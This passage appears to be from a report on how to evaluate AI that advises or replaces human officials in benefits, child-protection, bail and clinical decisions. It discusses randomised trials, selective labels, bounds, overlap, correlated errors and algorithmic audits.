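Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had undergone a Targeted Case Review. They describe the study as the first empirical research on the scheme, which they expect to reach millions of people in the coming years. Such interviews can record the burdens of being selected, but a sample of 22 is too small to establish how those burdens are distributed or what a new selection model would change.

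Official statistics may not capture selection either. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as sex or disability. In the reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department stated that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the requested figures. That statement would still be true if a model selected claims for review and staff then referred some of them for investigation.

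To evaluate the test, the department would need to record who or what selected each claim and mix in some claims chosen at random. The random claims would show how much better the model does than chance. If reviewers did not know how each claim was selected, the department could also be more confident that high scores were not leading them to find problems.

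## Evaluating AI that advises a human decision-maker

As long as officers decide every claim, an agency can test its software by randomly choosing which claims come with advice. It can do this even where the law requires a human decision, because the software never decides anything. In the benefit example, the trial would run as follows:

1. The software produces a recommendation for every new claim, and the agency stores it.
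2. A computer assigns each claim at random to one of two groups. Officers see the recommendation for claims in one group and not in the other.
3. Officers decide all the claims, with the same files and the same powers.
4. Nobody tells claimants which group they are in.
5. Months later, the agency compares the two groups' decisions and what happened to the claimants, such as rent arrears and successful appeals.

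The trial measures the effect of making advice available in the existing office, whether or not officers used it. If officers opened the recommendation for only 70 per cent of the claims that had one, the other 30 per cent are still counted in the group with advice. This suits an agency that can offer its staff a tool but can't make them consider its recommendations. The trial doesn't measure how accurate the software is, and it doesn't measure the effect of replacing officers, because officers decided the claims in both groups.

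Randomising claim by claim can make the advice look less useful than it is, because an officer who learns from the software to check for a second employer may start doing so on claims that come without advice. Randomising officers instead of claims avoids this but, like randomising whole offices, gives a less precise result. Repeat cases are another complication. A family reported to child protection three times has three chances of landing in the advice group if each report is randomised separately, so researchers may need to assign each family once and keep it in the same group.

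### Trials that followed the people affected

Many trials measure only how AI advice affects the decision-maker, not the people subject to the decision. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that only 5 of 11 studies reported any outcome for patients. Some of the best evidence on people subject to AI-advised decisions comes from child protection.

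Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers have minutes to decide whether to investigate a report about a child. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's history with the agency. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and each household stayed in its original group. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, a difference that is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

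When the score was available, the teams chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families or more of the children with high scores. Custody, siblings and recent changes also came up more often in the notes of their discussions. Grimon and Mills suggest that, with the score, the teams did not have to piece together the family's history and could give more attention to the new report.

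*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) also tested a risk score, using 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. There, supervisors who saw the score did place more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and give them more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, but this is weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in injuries, because moving a child also changes who is around to report a problem. Both trials found benefits for children, but staff used the scores differently, so an agency could not have predicted the effect from the score's accuracy alone.

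*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) also reports a trial of this kind, using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now old. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the model's advice. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model read their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officers could ignore.

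Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and between clinics, however, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (95 per cent confidence interval, 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The direction probably changed because assigning officers to the groups had split the patients at each clinic unevenly. At one clinic, for example, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with AI.

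The trial found no clear effect on patients, though doctors who reviewed a sample of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as better. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in hospitalisation and death would have taken more than 100,000 patients, which helps explain why researchers often measure the quality of notes instead.

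### Selective labels

In the Kenyan trial, researchers could phone every patient and ask what had happened. But often the decision prevents evaluators from seeing the outcome they need. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians use the term "selective labels problem" for cases like this, where an outcome is visible only for people who received a certain decision.

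Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Loan officers approve 600 of them, and 60 of those borrowers (10 per cent) default. The bank then runs an AI system on the same applications. The system would also have approved 600 applicants, some of them different people.

| | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and AI both approve | 500 | 45 |
| Officers approve, AI refuses | 100 | 15 |
| Officers refuse, AI approves | 100 | Unknown |
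| Officers and AI both refuse | 300 | Unknown, but neither would lend |

If *d* is the number of defaults among the 100 people whom only the AI would have approved, its default rate is

(45 + *d*) / 600.

The bank has no repayment record for these 100 people. If all of them would have repaid, the AI's default rate is 7.5 per cent. If none would have, it is 24.2 per cent. The officers' rate of 10 per cent lies inside that range, so the data cannot show whether the AI or the officers choose borrowers better. The AI is better if fewer than 15 of the 100 would have defaulted, and worse if more than 15 would have.

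Among the 500 applicants whom both would approve, 9 per cent defaulted. If the missing 100 would have defaulted at the same rate, the AI's overall rate would be 9 per cent and it would beat the officers. But their rate might have been different, because the officers turned them down, perhaps for a good reason that isn't in the data. An applicant might have mentioned on the phone that her employer was closing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that private information of this kind can make evaluations of an algorithm misleading. The officers might instead have been prejudiced against people who would have repaid, in which case 9 per cent is too high.

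*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives an exact answer if the recorded data account for everything relevant in the officers' choices and every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. Nobody can confirm the first condition from the data. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) makes the more general point that all methods for filling in missing outcomes rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. A bank can find out by lending to a random sample of the 100 and accepting the losses, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing people at random.

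The table also shows that outcomes are missing only where the AI is more lenient than the officers. Where it is stricter, evaluators can check its choices, because the officers lent to the 100 people it would have rejected, and 15 of them defaulted.

### Measuring errors in bail decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the decisions of a human alone, a human with AI and the AI alone, using a trial in which the AI never decides. The trial randomises whether the human receives the AI's advice, and the analysis explicitly accounts for selective labels. The paper applies this method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

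Soon after an arrest, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail, which requires one. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system, much simpler than a language model. It scores the person's risk from age and nine facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Judges received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly selected half of cases.

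The framework needs three assumptions:

- **Single-blinding.** The advice can affect the arrested person's behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told someone about a high score and the news itself changed what they did.
- **Unconfounded assignment.** Once recorded characteristics are taken into account, whether a case comes with advice has nothing to do with how the person would behave or how the judge would decide. Randomisation guarantees this.
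- **Overlap.** Every kind of case has some chance of coming with advice and some chance of coming without it.

The notation also assumes that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another, so the analysis covers only first arrests. The method assumes nothing about how the judge decides, so it works even if the judge relies on a police affidavit or a lawyer's remarks that researchers never see. This is its main advantage over the assumptions that the bank would need.

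An error is then a mismatch between the decision and what the person would have done on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime without it. If FN and FP are the shares of all cases with each error, the expected loss is

*R* = FN + *ℓ* × FP,

where *ℓ* is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release followed by a crime. With *ℓ* = 1, *R* is simply the share of wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also define errors for missed court dates and new violent crime.

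### How the comparison works with and without advice

In slides for a talk with the same title, Imai (2025) gives the counts for new crimes:

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

False negatives are in the top row, and they fell by 1.1 percentage points. False positives are in the cash bail row, but they can't be counted because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

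Randomisation gets round this. On average, the two groups contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of those people received either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a false positive. If the share of correct releases goes up, the share of false positives must go down by the same amount:

FP(with) − FP(alone) = −[TN(with) − TN(alone)],

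where TN is the share of correct releases. That share rose by 0.7 points, so false positives fell by an estimated 0.7 points. Nobody knows the judge's false positive rate in either group, but the difference between the groups is known up to chance.

Together, the raw counts suggest that wrong decisions were 1.7 percentage points less common with the PSA. After adjusting for the characteristics of the cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues find no statistically significant change in either kind of error or in the total. The *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the total, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way. With 2,000 cases, the trial had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a true 5-point change. It therefore rules out a large improvement in the judge's accuracy, but not a smaller one that would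 still matter to a court.

### What can only be bounded for the PSA alone

The PSA did not set bail for any group of arrested people, but it made a recommendation in every case, so researchers can see where it differed from the judge. Among the 943 cases that the judge decided alone, the PSA would have been harsher in 195 and more lenient in 89. In the other 659 they agreed, so both were right or both were wrong.

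The 195 are like the loans that only the officers approved. The judge released these people on signature bonds, so researchers know who was arrested again. The 89 received cash bail, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the PSA was right and the judge wrong every time, and the reverse is true if all 89 would have committed crimes. The gap between the PSA's errors and the judge's can therefore vary by 2 × 89 = 178 cases out of 943, or 19 percentage points.

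Collecting more cases would not shrink that range. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it somewhat by using both groups, since the judge sometimes releases kinds of people with advice that the judge would not release without it. The result is still a range of possible values, which statisticians call bounds, but it can settle the comparison if the whole range lies on one side of zero.

It did so for false positives. If fewer than 106 of the 195 were arrested again, the PSA would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, even if all 89 would have behaved well. The paper's bounds, which also allow for sampling error, show substantially more false positives for the PSA alone but do not generally show a difference in false negatives.

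The overall ranking depends on *ℓ*. Ben-Michael and colleagues find the judge alone preferable to the PSA alone when an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the result is ambiguous. They did not find the PSA alone preferable at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

A comparison in the supporting information makes this result weaker evidence for human judgement. Releasing everyone on a signature bond, with no cash bail, does better than the judge once a false positive is roughly twice as bad as a false negative. That covers nearly all of the range in which the judge clearly does better than the PSA. The PSA did worse than the judge mainly because it was harsh, and a more lenient threshold might have done better.

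The method works for any system whose decisions researchers can compute afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and it received none of the affidavits or arguments that the judge did.

Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. The supporting information applies the framework to 3,521 offenders in Pennsylvania, where a risk tool was more lenient than the judge in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent in Dane County. The Pennsylvania data had no randomised advice to help narrow the bounds. The bounds included zero for every comparison, so the data could not show whether the tool was better or worse than the judges.

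### From better decisions to better outcomes

The bail paper used interim data, covering the first 12 of 30 months of randomisation, and describes its results as an illustration. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports on the whole trial. The PSA affected decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the recommendation was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. But 28 per cent of people in the PSA group were accused of or committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly between the groups either.

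Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and cash bail may deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would behave differently because of the bail decision. If so, even perfect predictions could not have improved outcomes much.

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the error measure treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even someone who would commit the same crime after paying bail. To count only the cash bail decisions that prevented a crime, researchers would need to know how each person would behave under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions. A system can therefore score well on accuracy without benefiting the public or the person in jail.

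### Do people and AI do better together?

The bail trial is one of the few that let researchers evaluate all three arrangements. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them with AI that predates language models. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. Humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than humans alone where humans outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed humans.

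Newer models have not changed this pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that was restricted to generative AI. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, which AI agents found and read.

| Human with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the shortfall has not clearly grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from comparisons that included the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The results vary far more than chance would explain, and they mix speed, accuracy and creative quality across many tasks. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a benefits office. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations performed better when people and AI handled different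 parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies.

Experiments in medical diagnosis suggest that part of the shortfall comes from how people and AI share the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians used a system that set out its own assessment beside theirs and discussed where the two differed. They averaged 82 to 85 per cent, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians working with it. *The effect of medical explanations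 from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice also had a large effect on how well physicians did.

These experiments could score the AI alone because written cases have known answers, but they couldn't show how patients would fare because no patient received the treatment. Trials with real patients, children or defendants measure outcomes that matter to the people affected, but so far most have left the decision with a human. The evidence on how AI performs alone and the evidence on what happens to people therefore come largely from different studies.

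### Why advice trials do not settle how the AI would do alone

Suppose officers at each of two agencies decide 85 per cent of claims correctly without software. At the first agency, the software alone is right on 80 per cent of claims. It detects payslips that officers overlook but often misreads hospital letters, and officers catch those errors. With its advice, they decide 92 per cent of claims correctly. A trial of the advice would be a success, yet letting the software decide would lower accuracy to 80 per cent, below what officers achieved without it. At the second agency, the software alone is right on 95 per cent of claims, but officers distrust it and stay at 85 per cent. A trial there would find no effect, although the software would have done much better alone.

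The agency in the Colorado trial resembles the first agency. The score did not use the new allegation, so it could be low for a child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate, and high for a child with a long history whose new report described nothing that counted as abuse. Social workers handled both situations because they had heard the report. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided, but they estimate from the available data that the algorithm would probably have done worse than workers who had the score.

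People can also prevent some of the harm from bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the Kenyan tool and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final notes. Clinicians left out the rest, which nobody would have caught if the model had been writing prescriptions itself.

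Goh and colleagues' trial is closer to the second agency, since the physicians gained little from a model that outscored them by a wide margin. The same may have happened in the later Kenyan trial. Doctors who reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had triggered a red alert rated 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But the clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of cases, and the reviewers judged their decision on whether to follow it unjustified in 72 per cent. The weak result for patients may therefore be due more to low uptake of the advice than to the model.

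That still doesn't show that GPT-4o would have treated those patients better alone. It was reading notes by a clinical officer who had examined the patient, asked about symptoms and chosen what to write down. Without the officer, something else would have to collect that information, and the quality of the advice would depend on how well it did so.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested both kinds of use at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Having an algorithm, rather than managers, assign cases to analysts reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggesting completion dates raised it by about 4 points. Support did better than replacement in this experiment, but the two tools did different jobs. To isolate the effect of handing over the decision, the agency would also have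 had to show managers the algorithm's assignments and let them choose.

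## What evaluation loses when no human decides

Suppose the benefits agency is satisfied with its software's advice and lets the software decide every claim from 1 January. Evaluators can then no longer compare the software's decision on a new claim with an officer's. The agency still has its archive, but that contains only decisions on earlier claims.

### Comparing the software with the archive

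The agency could run the software on last year's claims and count how often it disagrees with the officers. But because of selective labels, the agency would not learn how the people the officers refused would have fared with the money.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) examines how much such records can show. It treats data from before deployment as a trial with a control group but no treatment group. The model raises alerts about people at risk, and the method assumes that a correct alert leaves people no worse off than before and a wrong one leaves them no better off. Under these assumptions, the old records give a range for the model's effect. The range became much wider when the model raised alerts for risk scores above 1 instead of only above 3, because it then acted on many more people, so old records are less informative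 about systems that would change more cases.

The agency could also compare claimants before and after the switch. But if the share behind with the rent rose from 9 to 12 per cent, the cause could be higher rents or a factory closure, because the agency did not randomly assign claims to officers or the software. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026), a framework for evaluating automated decision systems, mentions event studies, which compare outcomes before and after deployment. If arrears had stayed at 9 per cent for three years and jumped for claims decided from January, when the software took over, and nothing else changed that month, the software would be the likely cause. This reasoning gets weaker with time because the eligibility rules may be different three years after the switch, and the archive contains no decisions by officers under the new rules.

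Switching offices one at a time, in random order, gives a better comparison until the last office switches, when the comparison group stops growing. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that used this method to introduce into Welsh primary care a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions.

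Software companies have a similar problem when they let an automated test decide which product changes go live. Before that, they have a test score and a measured effect on users for each change. Afterwards, according to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), they measure the effect only for changes they still send to an experiment. In the paper's example of a customer-support agent, changes with high test scores could gradually stop solving customers' problems while the data from the remaining experiments "can look exactly as before". A benefits agency that trusts its software's scores could miss a similar decline.

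The agency could pay former officers to decide a sample of current claims again on paper. This would show where people disagree with the software, but not what would have happened to the claimants if the officers' decisions had applied, since only the software's decisions took effect. The officers might also take less care than they used to, because they would know that nobody's income depended on their answers.

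### Overlap

Overlap is the condition that similar people have some chance of receiving each possible decision. Write *X* for everything on record about a claimant and *D* = 1 for an award. Overlap holds for claimants with the record *x* if

0 < P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*) < 1.

For example, among 100 claimants with the same earnings and similar injuries, officers might pay 60 and refuse 40. An evaluator could then compare the two groups' debts a year later. If the officers had paid all 100, there would be no similar refused claimants to compare them with.

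Overlap does not make the comparison fair by itself. The officers may have paid the 60 because they sounded more desperate on the phone, and desperate people may be more likely to fall into debt whatever happens to their claim. Differences in leniency between officers can solve this problem if chance determines who gets which claim. Suppose the more lenient half of the officers pay 60 per cent of their claimants and the stricter half pay 50 per cent. Six months later, 13 per cent of the lenient officers' claimants are behind with the rent, compared with 15 per cent of the strict officers' claimants. The two groups of claimants were alike on average, so the estimated effect of an award is

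(13 − 15) / (60 − 50) = −0.2,

or a 20-point lower risk of arrears. The estimate applies to the claimants whose result depended on which officer they got. It assumes that the lenient officers would pay everyone whom the strict ones would, and that officers affect claimants' rent only through the award. Nobody designed this experiment. It exists because people doing the same job disagree.

Differences in leniency can also help to test an algorithm that has never decided a case. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, did this with bail decisions in New York City. They started with the defendants the most lenient judges had released, since the records showed how they behaved after release. They then had an algorithm select the riskiest for jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the resulting crime rates. If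 a single algorithm had already replaced all the judges, there would have been no lenient judges' cases to start from.

A fixed cut-off removes the variation. If the software pays every claimant whose probability of being entitled is above 0.25, P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*) is 1 above that score and 0 below it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* points out that a system's output is usually a function of recorded characteristics with no random element, which violates overlap.

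Evaluators can still compare people close to the cut-off. Claimants who score 0.24 and 0.26 probably differ very little, but only those at 0.26 get the money, so a difference in their later debts is probably an effect of the award. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It gives no reliable estimate for someone who scores 0.60 or 0.05, and the worst mistakes may affect people far from the cut-off. If the software misreads the warehouse worker's hospital letter and scores her 0.03, the comparison will not include her.

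All of this concerns the effect of an award, but to decide whether to keep the software, the agency needs to know the effect of changing who decides. Estimating that effect requires a different kind of overlap. Let *W* = 1 if an officer decides the claim. From 1 January, P(*W* = 1 | *X* = *x*) is zero for every claimant, including those who score 0.24 and 0.26. An evaluator could learn exactly what an award does for people near the cut-off and still not know whether officers would have made better choices about whom to pay. The method that Ben-Michael and colleagues used for bail works without overlap in the judge's decisions, but only if a judge is still deciding cases.

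### Errors that affect every case at once

Replacing many caseworkers with one system also changes how mistakes are distributed, even if the average number stays the same. Suppose 50 caseworkers handle 200 claims each, and a new rule about part-time earnings affects 20 of each caseworker's claims. Each caseworker has a 10 per cent chance of misapplying the rule and getting all 20 wrong. A single system that handles all 10,000 claims has the same 10 per cent chance of misapplying the rule, but if it does, it gets all 1,000 affected claims wrong.

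The expected number of errors is 100 in both cases. If the caseworkers misread the rule independently of each other, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from its average, is

20 × √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 42.

For the system, it is

1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 300.

| | 50 caseworkers | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 42 | 300 |
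| Chance of no errors | 0.5% | 90% |
| Chance of more than 200 errors | About 1% | 10% |

The system will most likely make no errors, and an agency that cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. But 1,000 wrongful refusals in one month could overwhelm an appeals office that easily handles 100, and people who wait a year for their appeals to be heard may lose their homes.

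The example exaggerates the difference, because real caseworkers share training, managers and written guidance. If their misreadings of the rule have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 42 to about 103. A badly written manual could raise it close to 300. Human caseworkers can also all fail at once, though usually some of them read the rule for themselves or remember how a similar one worked.

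Shared errors are also harder to notice from the decisions alone. If 5 of 50 caseworkers misread the rule, they refuse claims that their colleagues would pay, and a supervisor who compares refusal rates can see that something is wrong. If the software applies the rule wrongly, it treats every affected claim the same way, so the record looks consistent.

A large number of decisions can mislead evaluators. Ten thousand claims give a precise estimate of how often this system refuses people, but they are only one test of whether a system of this kind will misread a new rule. Another rule change or a software update creates a new 10 per cent chance that the system will misread a rule, and last year's good record may be little help in predicting whether it will.

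### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Anyone who counts errors has to know which decision would have been right. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These estimates depend on the outcome the researchers scored, but a judge may have been weighing other things, such as violence, racial equity or what jail would do to a defendant's family. An algorithm can seem better than a judge because the score leaves out something the judge was trying to achieve, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted-payoff bias.

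The researchers checked some of these aims and found that the algorithm could reduce crime while reducing racial disparities in jailing. This makes it less likely that the judges' other aims explain the gap, but the researchers could not check aims that nobody recorded. While judges are still deciding, an evaluator can ask them why they released someone the algorithm rated dangerous, then add the missing aim to the score. After a replacement, the system keeps optimizing for the outcome it was given, and judges no longer make decisions that could alert an evaluator to a missing aim.

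In other cases, even a complete list of aims would not produce a right answer. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when the options can be compared but are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang distinguishes this from ignorance, so the choice would still be hard if the decision-maker knew all the facts.

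Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates the idea with a choice between working as an accountant and as a musician. Suppose neither career seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should settle the matter, but for many people it would not. So the careers were not equal to begin with. Kozlovski's public example is whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

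A benefits agency faces the same question if it has one rehabilitation place left and two claimants, one in worse pain and one more likely to recover. If Chang is right, an evaluator can't mark either choice as an error. Officers might split evenly on such pairs, which would at least suggest that the choice was hard. Software with fixed weights would always favour the same kind of claimant. Its decisions would look like the correct application of a formula, and an evaluator couldn't tell from them that the choice was hard.

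There are good reasons not to give this point much weight. Officers can split evenly because they are tired or poorly trained, so disagreement is only weak evidence of a hard choice. It's also unclear whether claimants benefit when officers resolve hard choices one at a time, since two people in the same position might get different answers depending on who opened the file. An agency could debate the question openly, commit to helping the worst off, and have software apply that policy. Humans would then have made the hard choice when they set the policy.

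Chang expects machines that make choices for people to become more common regardless of what anyone recommends, and proposes designing them to recognise hard choices and bring in a human, rather than limiting all machines to advice. Chang argues that flipping a coin is permissible under uncertainty or between options that cannot be compared, but never to settle a hard choice. A system built on this proposal would also help evaluators, because it would leave a record of human judgements on the cases where an error rate is least informative. But it would have to distinguish hard choices from close scores, because two claimants can have nearly equal scores without being on a par.

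### Why a system can be easier to examine than an official

In many ways, however, the human office was no easier to evaluate than the automated one. An officer who refuses a claim may give a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal, and may sincerely believe it. An evaluator can't give the same officer the same claim again with a different surname and expect a fresh decision. If the officer has left, nobody can question them. Many agencies never measured how accurate their officers were, so when they replace those officers they may lose a basis for comparison that they had never used.

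Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect because the people who build them have to choose an outcome to predict, the data to learn from and the inputs to use. If the law makes them keep records of those choices, an investigator can examine each one and test what happens when it changes, which is impossible with a manager's intuition about who would fit in.

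In the benefits office, an evaluator could take 10,000 stored claims, change only the claimant's sex on each, and run them again overnight. If 130 decisions changed, the evaluator would know which claims they were. The same method can show how many refusals depend on a missing payslip, or whether claimants with two employers do worse than claimants who earn the same total from one. Researchers have tested human employers by sending them pairs of fictitious job applications, but they can send only a few to each employer. They also never see how one employer would have treated both versions of the same application.

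Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, make a similar case about American discrimination law. A practice can break that law by disadvantaging a protected group without justification, even if nobody intended it. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court held that workers could not sue as a group over pay and promotion, because thousands of managers had used their discretion in different ways. But in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court described an AI screening system as a "unified policy" and let a nationwide collective action go ahead. Kim and Eisler argue that an algorithm is the kind of single, specified practice that plaintiffs must identify. An investigator can also remove an input linked to race, run the algorithm again and measure whether the disparity shrinks, but has no comparable test for a human manager.

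Kim and Eisler answer the objection that AI is a black box by pointing out that human thought is one too. Investigators can compare a system's results for different groups without seeing inside it. This works even for language models, which can give different answers to the same input, because the pattern over thousands of runs stays stable. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which language models assessed about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities.

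Known rules can also produce usable experiments. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, start from the fact that an algorithm can respond only to the inputs it receives. An analyst who has the same inputs and the rule can therefore rule out any influence from a private impression of the claimant. When officers decide, evaluators usually have more trouble defending the assumption that there was no such influence than any other assumption.

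Their method extends the comparison near a cut-off to rules with many inputs. Let *A*(*x*) be the probability that the algorithm approves someone with the characteristics *x*. Narita and Yata average *A* over all the points within a small distance *δ* of *x*, and define the approximate propensity score as the limit of that average as *δ* shrinks to zero. Data from the algorithm can identify the effect of a decision at *x* only if this score lies strictly between 0 and 1. For a fixed cut-off, the score is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the boundary. To apply the method to a complicated rule, an analyst does the following:

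1. Take a real case and generate many artificial cases with nearly the same characteristics.
2. Run the algorithm on them and record the share it approves.
3. Keep the real cases for which that share is above 0 and below 1.
4. Use the algorithm's decisions on those cases to estimate the effect, adjusting for the share.

Nobody has to work out where the boundary is, which would be very hard with dozens of inputs.

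Narita and Yata applied this to American relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated with a rule based on hospital characteristics. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. With the adjustment, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect on such outcomes. The simple analysis had mixed the effect of the money with differences between the hospitals that received it. If officials had chosen the hospitals by judgement, Narita and Yata could not have made this correction.

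These advantages undo some of the losses. The natural experiments partly restore overlap between awards and refusals, at least for people near a boundary. A language model whose answers vary from run to run would also create overlap away from any boundary, since similar claimants would sometimes get different decisions. An agency would struggle to defend that to the people refused, though. Rerunning the system also helps with shared errors. When one claimant's appeal reveals that the software misapplied the rule on part-time earnings, the agency can find and correct all 1,000 affected claims in an afternoon. If caseworkers had made the error, the agency would have to work out which of them had misapplied the rule and reopen their files.

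However, the human comparator is still missing. Rerunning the software shows what it would have decided about a different claim, but not what an officer would have decided about this one or whether the claimant would now be in debt. The hospital study estimates the effect of receiving money and does not estimate whether officials would have allocated it better. For decisions with no right answer, an evaluator can read the software's weights to see which claimants it favours, whereas most officers couldn't explain their own decisions as fully. Someone still has to judge whether those weights are acceptable.

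Testing with altered inputs also has limits. Changing the sex on a claim doesn't change the work history, which sex may already have affected through years spent caring for children. A system could make no use of sex and still refuse more women who are just as entitled as the men it pays. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare people with similar qualifications or needs, and can do so for officials as well as software. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single approach for both, which looks for decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another.

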